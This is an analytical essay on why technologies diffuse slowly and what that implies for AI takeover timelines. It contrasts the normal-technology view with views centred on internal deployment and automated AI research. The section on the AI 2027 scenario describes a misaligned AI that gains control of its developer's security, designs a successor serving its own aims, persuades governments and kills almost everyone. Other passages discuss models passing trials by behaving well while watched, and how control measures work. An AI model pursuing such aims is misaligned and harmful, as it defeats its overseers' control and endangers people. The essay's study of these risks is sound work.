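# Why cheap, capable machines are adopted slowly, and what that implies for AI takeover timelines

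## Adoption, control and takeover: the terms of the question

The diffusion of a technology is its spread among possible users over time. Diffusion is often slow even when the technology is cheap and works well, and economists have studied the reasons since at least the 1950s. Their findings are now relevant to the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over outcomes that matter to a society and people can no longer take that control back. Some people expect slow adoption to delay a takeover for a long time. Others think a takeover would depend little on how many firms use AI, or that widespread use is itself the danger.

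The elevator is a well-known example of slow adoption. According to Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, manufacturers had an elevator that needed no operator by about 1900, but such elevators took more than fifty years to spread everywhere. Henn attributes the delay to fear, as passengers who stepped in and saw no operator stepped out again. In 1945, a strike by New York's elevator operators kept 1.5 million office workers from getting to work, and building owners demanded a change. The industry responded with advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons, a recorded voice in the car and a big red "stop" button. Cost does not explain the delay, or at least not its later years. Time's *Goods & Services* column reported that Otis Elevator's self-service system for an office building in Evanston, Illinois, cost only 2.5% more to install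 than operator-run cars, and the owner would have no operators to pay.

That story is a little too simple. In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) admits to having told it and now calls it "not quite true". By Miller's count, office towers began running elevators without operators twenty-five years after a self-running elevator first existed, and four ordinary forces closed that gap rather than the strike. The machine of 1900 was also limited, and Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes it as adequate for private houses and small apartment buildings. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car stopped level with the landing reliably only at fairly low speeds, according to Elevator World. Otis said that its later electronic system was the first to make self-service practical in a busy office building. So for part of the half-century, building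 owners were waiting for a machine that could do the job.

The question for AI is whether such delays would also delay a takeover. A single number of years cannot answer this, because "adoption" covers several events that can be decades apart, and an organisation can use a machine for a long time without giving it control of anything.

### From invention to full reliance

An invention exists once somebody has shown that a thing can be done. Product development turns it into something a customer can buy and use. First adoption is when a customer starts using it, and full reliance is when that customer has given up the old way of working. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and a given share of possible users relying on it. Measuring the lag from the invention would include product development time and make users look slower than they were.

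Economists have argued over this in the case of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). Paul David argued in the 1960s that most American farms had been too small for a reaper to pay. Alan Olmstead replied in the 1970s that neighbours could share one, and that David had wrongly treated the reaper of the 1830s as a finished machine when it was crude, heavy and unreliable. The sales record partly supports Olmstead. McCormick sold two reapers in 1840, which he later admitted were not very useful, and the McCormick brothers sold more than 5,000 in 1859.

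The dates are clearer for hybrid corn. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) recounts that the geneticist G. H. Shull suggested crossing inbred lines of corn in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to produce until Donald Jones found a better method of crossing in 1918. Iowa's experiment station got its hybrids to farmers in commercial quantities only in 1933, a quarter of a century after Shull's suggestion. Hybrid seed then went from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) points out that Southern farmers adopted hybrids later partly because breeders had to develop separate ones for each locality, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

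*The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in large companies, summarises the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory that an adopter passes through knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. On this account, most failures come during implementation and confirmation, after the organisation has decided to adopt, so a purchase is weak evidence that the organisation relies on what it bought.

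Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions for AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have large effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that AI will face the same delays as earlier technologies, since cloud services can distribute software almost at once and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. They advise basing safety measures on capability rather than deployment, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it.

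### The logistic curve

Griliches found that the spread of hybrid corn followed an S-shape almost everywhere, and summarised it with the logistic curve, which economists still use to describe diffusion:

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

F(t) is the share of possible use that the technology has reached at time t, where t is in years. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The midpoint, t0, is the date when F equals half of K. The coefficient b sets the speed, and exp is the exponential function. F grows at the rate bF(1 − F/K), so growth is slow at the start because F is small, fastest at the midpoint, and slow again near the ceiling because little room remains.

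The speed of adoption is usually measured as the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. When F is 0.1K, exp(−b(t − t0)) equals 9, so t = t0 − ln(9)/b. When F is 0.9K, it equals 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/b. The time between them is 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.4/b years, which is 29 years when b is 0.15 and 10 years when b is 0.44. Iowa's rise from 6% to 90% in five years implies a b of about 1 if the ceiling was the whole acreage, so the climb from 10% to 90% would have taken a little over four years.

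Griliches also found that profit explained a good deal of why the numbers differed from place to place. Farmers switched faster where hybrids added more bushels per acre and where each farm grew more corn. A bigger gain is a stronger incentive, and it also takes less time to notice. Profit affected the ceiling as well. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%, because yields there were so low and variable that the seed paid only on better or irrigated land. Some non-users have worked out that a machine would not pay for them, so they are not late adopters.

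Such a curve fits the path of adoption without explaining it, and Griliches himself called it a "summary device". It also describes a finished diffusion much better than it predicts one that has just begun. While F is far below K, the formula is close to K·exp(b(t − t0)), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives practically the same early figures as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. Griliches could find K by trying values until the plotted data made a straight line, because he had data from areas where the spread was nearly over. The formula keeps b constant, so a forecast from a technology's early years will be too slow if the technology becomes better or easier to install as it spreads.

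### How many use it, and how much

F can measure either the share of adopters, meaning the fraction of possible users who have the technology at all, or the intensity of use, meaning how much of an adopter's work the technology does. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted all of a corn crop with hybrid seed on the first try, so in Iowa the share of farmers who had tried it was higher than the share of land planted with it.

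Driverless metros show a wider gap. The first opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, and Railway Technology credits the lines built since then with an enviable record for safety and punctuality. Decades later, International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported that nearly a quarter of the world's 157 metro cities had a driverless line, but that such lines made up just 6% of metro infrastructure. *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), from the international public transport association UITP, counted 64 driverless lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018. In 2023, 42 years after Kobe, they still accounted for only 9% of the world's metro length, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. Adoption therefore looks much further along when measured by the share of metro cities with a driverless line than by the share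 of the network that is driverless.

Intensity tends to lag where a machine is of little use alone. Complementary capital means the buildings, equipment, skills, software and procedures that a technology needs before it pays off. For example, an Ohio supermarket installed the first barcode scanner in 1974, but a scanner is worth having only if packages carry barcodes, and manufacturers had little reason to print barcodes until shops had scanners. Basker and Simcoe, two economists who traced the spread of the system through US company records, describe each side as preferring to wait for the other. Outside the food trade, large chains ended the wait by requiring barcodes from their suppliers, Kmart in 1983 and Walmart in 1987. Shops and suppliers spent some thirty years on the equipment and reorganisation that went with the scanner. A forecaster could have learned very little about any of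 this from the scanner's price. Integration cost is what an organisation spends, beyond the price of a machine, to make it work with the organisation's own data, equipment, staff and rules.

The need for complements is greatest with a general-purpose technology, one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in 1995. They describe most such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999). Their example is the electric motor, which gave factories cheaper energy but was also valuable because it allowed better factory designs. Owners were nevertheless slow to scrap old plants that still ran. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg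 call the mechanism innovational complementarity, meaning that an advance in the general technology makes research in the user's own field more productive. Part of the benefit therefore depends on inventions that users have yet to make. David and Wright worried that the concept of a general-purpose technology was "getting out of hand" because other scholars had applied it to so many things, from the waterwheel to lasers.

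### What it would mean for AI to be in control

Adoption figures count users, or hours, or acres. A takeover is about who decides, and that needs its own terms.

A critical function is an activity whose interruption would quickly harm the whole economy, such as electricity supply or payments. Effective control of a function is the power to decide what it does, whoever holds legal authority over it. New York's elevator operators brought the city to a halt in 1945 without any legal say over the buildings they worked in, but they could only interrupt the use of the buildings, not decide what they were for. An AI system that could black out a region would have a similar and frightening power to disrupt. It would have effective control of the electricity supply only if it also decided who got electricity and when, and nobody could overrule it.

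Organisations can rely on AI to very different degrees short of that. In a control room that decides which power stations should run, engineers might ask an AI system for advice and then make their own choice, so an error or a bad motive in the system affects the grid only if they fail to catch it. They might instead let the system prepare each order for a person to confirm. The protection this gives depends on whether that person has the time and knowledge to refuse. An engineer who confirms hundreds of orders an hour without checking them keeps the authority but has lost most of the control. A further degree is dependence with no fallback, where the system runs the grid and the company can't switch it off without cutting the power, because it no longer has the staff or equipment to run the grid any other way.

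This last kind of dependence is still not a takeover. Office towers depend on automatic elevators, but their owners remain in control because they can shut the elevators down for repair or replace them with another maker's. Conversely, an AI system might gain effective control of a function whose managers never adopted it, for instance by breaking into their computers. Wide adoption and loss of control can occur separately, and the disagreement is over how closely they are linked in practice.

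### Three views and the questions between them

There are three views of how adoption relates to takeover. The first is that AI can control only what organisations have handed over to it, so it gains control no faster than they adopt it. The second is that a takeover needs few adopters, possibly just one developer using its most capable models internally. The third is that people lose control through ordinary adoption, by making many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any seizure of power.

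People who hold these views tend to part ways on five questions:

- **Why was past adoption slow?** If users were mostly waiting for a better product, a very capable AI might face a short wait. If they were held up by old equipment and the work of reorganising, it might face a long one.
- **How fast is AI spreading?** The answer can differ a great deal between the share of firms that use it and the amount of their work it does.
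- **Can AI remove its own barriers?** A system that can do the work of integration would raise b as it spread, and history would then be a poor guide to its speed.
- **What would an AI have to control?** It might need most critical functions, or a handful, or only the computers it runs on. It also matters whether it could keep those functions going without human workers.
- **Does delay buy safety?** Extra years help if people use them to learn how to oversee AI and to keep fallbacks in working order. They help much less if developers' unreleased systems go on improving in the meantime, or if people spend those years giving up the fallbacks.

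## The view that control passes only as fast as organisations adopt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, not something like a separate species acting on its own. They still expect its effects to be profound and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their median forecast, the transformation takes decades, and people and organisations stay in charge of it.

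Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduced the essay to a claim about cause and effect. A long chain of events connects a more capable model to any change in society, and people can intervene at each step. Both benefits and risks arise when somebody puts AI to use, not when a developer builds it. They admit that many readers find this almost too obvious to state. If risk comes only with use, a highly capable model that nobody has put to work is not yet a danger, and the speed of AI research is a poor guide to how soon a takeover could happen.

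### Four stages and their speed limits

The chain has four stages: researchers find new methods, companies turn them into products, early users adopt the products, and finally organisations and institutions change to suit them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down.

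| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and worries about safety |
| Structural adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

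The speed at which AI methods improve matters least to the argument. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the decades in which the field neglected neural networks as a sign that AI researchers tend to follow one another, but they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. By November 2026 they no longer relied on slow progress in methods. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

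At the product stage, the obstacle is reliability. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but this is weak evidence that it can practise law, because a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. To become reliable, a product has to learn from real use, and where mistakes have serious consequences, its makers cannot let it make many. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, whereas a program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

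One of the essay's examples of product work that is hard to speed up has aged badly. It was the software around a social media feed, which can run to about a million lines and which people still had to write by hand, however good the model at its centre. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers at some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. The labour of programming is becoming less of a constraint on AI products.

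Users then need time to learn what a product is good for. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

The last stage, reorganising around the new technology, can take longest. Owners had to redesign whole factories before electric motors paid off, and air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of the delay. Such changes often need many parties to agree, which makes them slow and hard to predict. They are also the most relevant to takeover, because an organisation normally has to change who decides what before it lets a machine make important decisions.

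### Do the examples fit today's AI?

The essay's main evidence of caution came from about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations had reason to be careful. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

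AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that these examples are from the 2010s and are now outdated. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions, hire people to connect it to the hospital's systems, and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything looks wrong. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted.

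Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, but their guide does discuss doctors' use of AI. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but note that this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They argue that most tasks are mundane even in dangerous professions, and that liability, professional codes and regulation discourage doctors from handing over the rest to AI. They also say their framework was never about one kind of AI, so a change of technique does not refute it.

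The figures of 76% and 12% almost certainly measure different things. The objection does defeat the inference from sepsis predictors to language models, since a person who only wants advice can use a general chatbot with almost no integration work. But in both surveys the doctor still decides. A hospital that wanted an AI system to prescribe drugs by itself would still need meetings, lawyers and insurers. So advice from AI can spread much faster than the essay's examples suggest while doctors keep control over decisions, at least until they stop checking the advice.

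### Why self-improving AI would still have to wait

Many people who expect a takeover soon expect it to begin with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does the research better still. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Testing an economic policy requires a society willing to try it, and they doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers run many more experiments on people. A company may also refuse to share the records from which an AI system could learn its business.

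If the four stages followed one another, self-improvement would shorten the first, perhaps to almost nothing, but most of the waiting time would remain. In practice the stages overlap because products improve as people use them, so slow use also slows their improvement.

This reasoning holds only if the outside limits don't depend on how capable the AI is. Some surely don't, such as the time a tumour takes to grow. But others are work that a capable AI might do, such as preparing an application to a regulator, or opinions that it might change. The 2025 guide conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved AI self-improvement.

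Narayanan (2026) has since made that concession more prominently. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026, he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues, who said in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, now plan to measure progress towards it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues still expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. But their view was supposed to hold with or without self-improvement, and it now assumes that no such discontinuity occurs, while their opponents' forecasts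 depend on one occurring.

### Keeping control without solving alignment

The argument so far is about time, and it is that better capabilities will not overcome the economic barriers to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match those of its developers or users, and that keeping control isn't even particularly hard. In their guide, they say that a reader can accept either the economic argument or this safety argument without the other.

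The safety argument starts from a distinction between capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. More capable AI leads to a loss of control only if it also acquires power. People who fear superintelligence tend to regard that step as unstoppable, so they try to make sure that an all-powerful AI would be benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from acquiring the power. They don't propose that a person approve every action, because the person would become a rubber stamp or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use:

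- giving a system access only to what its task requires
- making its actions reversible
- stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold
- auditing it before and during use

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that firms will mostly keep AI under control without being told to, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good for business. But their essay contains a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety in their recommendation algorithms, competition from TikTok made matters worse, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a social harm is much harder to trace to a news feed than a crash is to a car. Harm from a gradual loss of control over an organisation's decisions would surely be hard to trace too.

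Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. That works for a system that is stupid or over-literal, but one that behaved well because it was on trial would pass, and a longer trial would only make people trust it more. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage of being able to inspect a system's internals and can use other AI to help. Slow adoption gives defenders more time to work on the problem, but no way to know whether they have solved it.

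AI would also be harder to control if it could out-think or persuade the people overseeing it. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in both areas.

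*AI is not normal technology* cites a controlled study, published in Nature in 2025, in which GPT-4 with personalised arguments was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. This doesn't strictly contradict the prediction about persuasion, because people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The essay had already called even gifts to charity a weak test, since people often give voluntarily, and an overseer has more to lose from being talked into something dangerous. The result is slight evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction, which is that people already persuade about as well as anything could. A contest with trained persuaders would be a better test.

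The forecasting prediction is still open. The same critique cites estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute that language models had passed the median member of the public, were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and would match them in mid-2027. Matching them would not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was especially about teams of trained forecasters using simple software.

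Some readers accept only half the case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the writer Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their response for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, say that Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. For takeover, accepting only the economic half would mean that AI reaches critical functions late and that nobody can be sure of controlling it when it does.

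### Slow sectors, slow firms and slower AI

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about timing based on the make-up of the economy. He begins with cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of the economy. AI would strengthen this tendency by making the fast sectors more productive. Much of American output already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly or use it badly, pointing to university faculty senates as an example.

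Cowen adds that faster machines make human delays more important. Suppose that finding a drug takes two years and getting it tested and approved takes eight. AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to 8.2. Economists use the O-ring model to describe teamwork in which the weakest member sets the standard for everyone. In work shared with AI, that member will soon be the human, so much of the extra intelligence would be wasted.

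Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but far from explosive growth. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, and says his view doesn't depend on pessimism about the models. But it does depend on measuring AI's effect by national output. A university that ignores AI holds down measured growth, but this doesn't prevent an AI system from getting into the electricity grid.

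Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued in a note under the heading "Recursive Technology ≠ Recursive Adoption" that AI may speed up its own development, but firms will not install it at a compounding rate. Integration is costly, governments introduce regulation, and later users gain less than earlier ones, so adoption follows an S-curve and levels off. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post that quotes the note, agrees but adds that if firms that use AI well become much more productive, they may drive out the ones that don't. Even if few firms relied heavily on AI, those few might then hold much of the market.

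The early part of an S-curve fits either a high ceiling or a low one, so the curve does not settle this. The threat from new competitors also varies by industry. A start-up can take customers from a slow software company in months, but it can't easily build a second electricity grid. The Citadel argument is therefore stronger for some critical functions than for the office work the note was mostly about.

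Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is often grouped with these sceptics, though much of his doubt concerns AI itself. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the debate, he put the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years. He doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power and little new data from the world could keep improving each other for many rounds before the gains ran out. His median date for full automation is 2040.

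Erdil's earlier forecast was more conservative. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median for American economic growth above 5% a year. He now expects full automation sooner than that, though it would be a more drastic change. Because the two forecasts are about different events, they don't show exactly how far his view has moved.

Erdil's opponent in the debate was Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027 and puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. According to Patel, both thought their disagreement was fairly small and agreed that a serious plan is needed at either probability. Kokotajlo's track record is one reason to discount his dates for effects on society more than his dates for capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that his 2021 forecast was "eerily accurate" about AI technology but mostly wrong about social effects, even in their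 direction, as Kokotajlo conceded.

### The argument for a late takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue for a takeover date, and Cowen and Citadel Securities write about growth and jobs. Their claims can still be assembled into an argument that a takeover is far off:

1. To take over, an AI system needs effective control of many critical functions.
2. It can get that control only from the organisations that run those functions, when they adopt AI and let it decide. **(Weakest premise.)**
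3. Organisations take decades to adopt a technology that deeply, especially where mistakes are costly.
4. More capable AI will not shorten those decades much, because the main causes of delay lie outside the AI.
5. Therefore a takeover is decades away, even if AI far more capable than people arrives soon.

History supports the third premise best, but it describes typical organisations, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay excludes military AI from its analysis. AI developers are also atypical, since they can use their own models without waiting for a customer. Narayanan's keynote made the fourth premise conditional on there being no discontinuity.

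The second premise is the weakest because an AI system might take control without anyone handing it over. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to granting this in their Knight First Amendment Institute response to Thompson, which observes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They had human attackers in mind, but the same is true of an AI system that breaks into computers by itself. They propose to defend against such attacks through resilience, meaning better security and the ability to recover, and they list power grids and hospitals among the places that currently lack it. If a power grid is poorly defended, an AI system could break into it even if the operator would take decades to adopt AI.

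Causing harm is easier than taking control. An AI system that broke into a power grid might still need the engineers' cooperation to keep the power flowing. AI could therefore sabotage organisations that had not adopted it, but lasting control could still depend on adoption for as long as critical functions depend on human workers.

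## The view that a takeover needs few adopters

The share of firms that use AI is an average over millions of organisations, most of which run nothing that a whole economy depends on. Some people who worry about a takeover therefore think it is the wrong thing to measure. On their account, an AI developer could use its own models to automate AI research, and the result could be a system capable of gaining control through a few institutions while most offices were still running pilot projects. The argument has four premises:

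1. A developer can put a new model to work inside the company almost as soon as the model exists.
2. Models used in this way can take over AI research and make AI far more capable within months or a few years.
3. The resulting system has aims that its developer did not intend, and the developer keeps using it anyway.
4. Control of a few institutions is enough to gain control of an economy's critical functions.

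The history of slow adoption bears directly only on the last of these.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, including unreleased ones. It avoids most of the usual causes of delay. The developer doesn't have to choose a supplier or negotiate a contract, its code and data are already in a form a model can use, and the staff who have to change how they work are the people who know the model best.

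The AI Futures Project's reply to the normal-technology essay, written by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a point about the most aggressive adopters. That point is much stronger for AI developers than for doctors, because developers are among the most aggressive adopters and a failed experiment on a computer wastes time and money but harms no patient.

Statistics on business use would miss most of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that developers have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and loosely estimates that they run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The case for a lasting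 acceleration depends on including the unreleased models.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known version of the argument is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes month by month how an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of it is guesswork. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

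OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research and keeps the best ones to itself. In January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. OpenBrain doesn't release it, and apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 government officials know everything it can do. By March the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. The public gets a cheaper, weaker version only in July. Britain's AI safety institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but it learns nothing, because OpenBrain counts only release outside the company as deployment.

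Adoption elsewhere is patchy, as the history of technology would suggest. The US Department of Defense begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. In August 2027 the armed forces still have not connected the latest models to their command networks. Even at OpenBrain, by June 2027 a few researchers are slowing their AI teams by micromanaging them.

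By September the company has Agent-4, which is misaligned. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work and its security. In October AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, which would look fairly ordinary to an economist who looked at nothing else.

A quarter of remote jobs would still be very fast adoption. But the scenario could remain plausible with a much lower figure, because nothing that happens inside OpenBrain up to this point requires other companies to have replaced their staff.

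### What the takeover in 2030 depends on

The story then splits into two endings. Evidence has emerged that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and people stay in control. In the "race" ending, it keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind.

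Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. The US government, impressed by Agent-5's results and worried about China, brings it into policymaking and the armed forces. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and businesses adopt it quickly. Governments set up special economic zones where AI can build robots and factories without the usual regulations. In 2029 the United States and China accept a peace deal negotiated by their AI systems. In 2030, when robots can keep the economy going without people, the AI kills almost everyone.

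Nearly three years pass between the misaligned system's rise inside one company and the end of the story, and people have to make several large decisions along the way. They keep Agent-4 running, give its successor, Agent-5, a role in government, release Agent-5, and let it build an industrial base. Agent-5 is extremely persuasive and advises the people who make the later decisions, so these decisions are not independent safeguards. The decision to keep Agent-4 running comes before Agent-5 is advising anyone, and a handful of people could have made it differently.

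The race ending therefore needs few adopters at the start and many later. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect governments to hurry for fear of losing to China. But in their story, the Department of Defense still moves slowly through its procurement process in 2026, despite the same rivalry. Perhaps governments would break the rules for a system as capable as Agent-5, but that is a guess about how institutions behave under pressure, and faster AI research would not confirm it.

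The takeover itself may also happen before 2030. If both governments depend on AI advice, and AI runs the new factories and weapons, people may already have lost the ability to take back control by 2028 or 2029, before the killings make the loss obvious.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring how much AI was accelerating research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not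 surprise them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

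This is evidence only that internal deployment speeds up research. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Faster research also does not show that the models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

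### Could a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

A common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. With a fixed number of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

*AI 2027* allows for a shortage of chips. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about fifty times human speed, which gives them the working hours of 15 million people. They speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold, because OpenBrain lacks the chips to test all their ideas. In blog passages collected on a wiki page titled *ai 2027*, Alexander answers the objection by arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the chips they have. About half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed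 constant, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast.

METR's estimate makes it possible to work backwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much more research labour Anthropic would need in order to double its rate of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Suppose that algorithms and training compute each supplied half of past progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms would then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, and assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and the computing power available for experiments, C:

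rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × C)

If C stays on its old path, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. A tenfold increase here is worth more than a team ten times the size, because it is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

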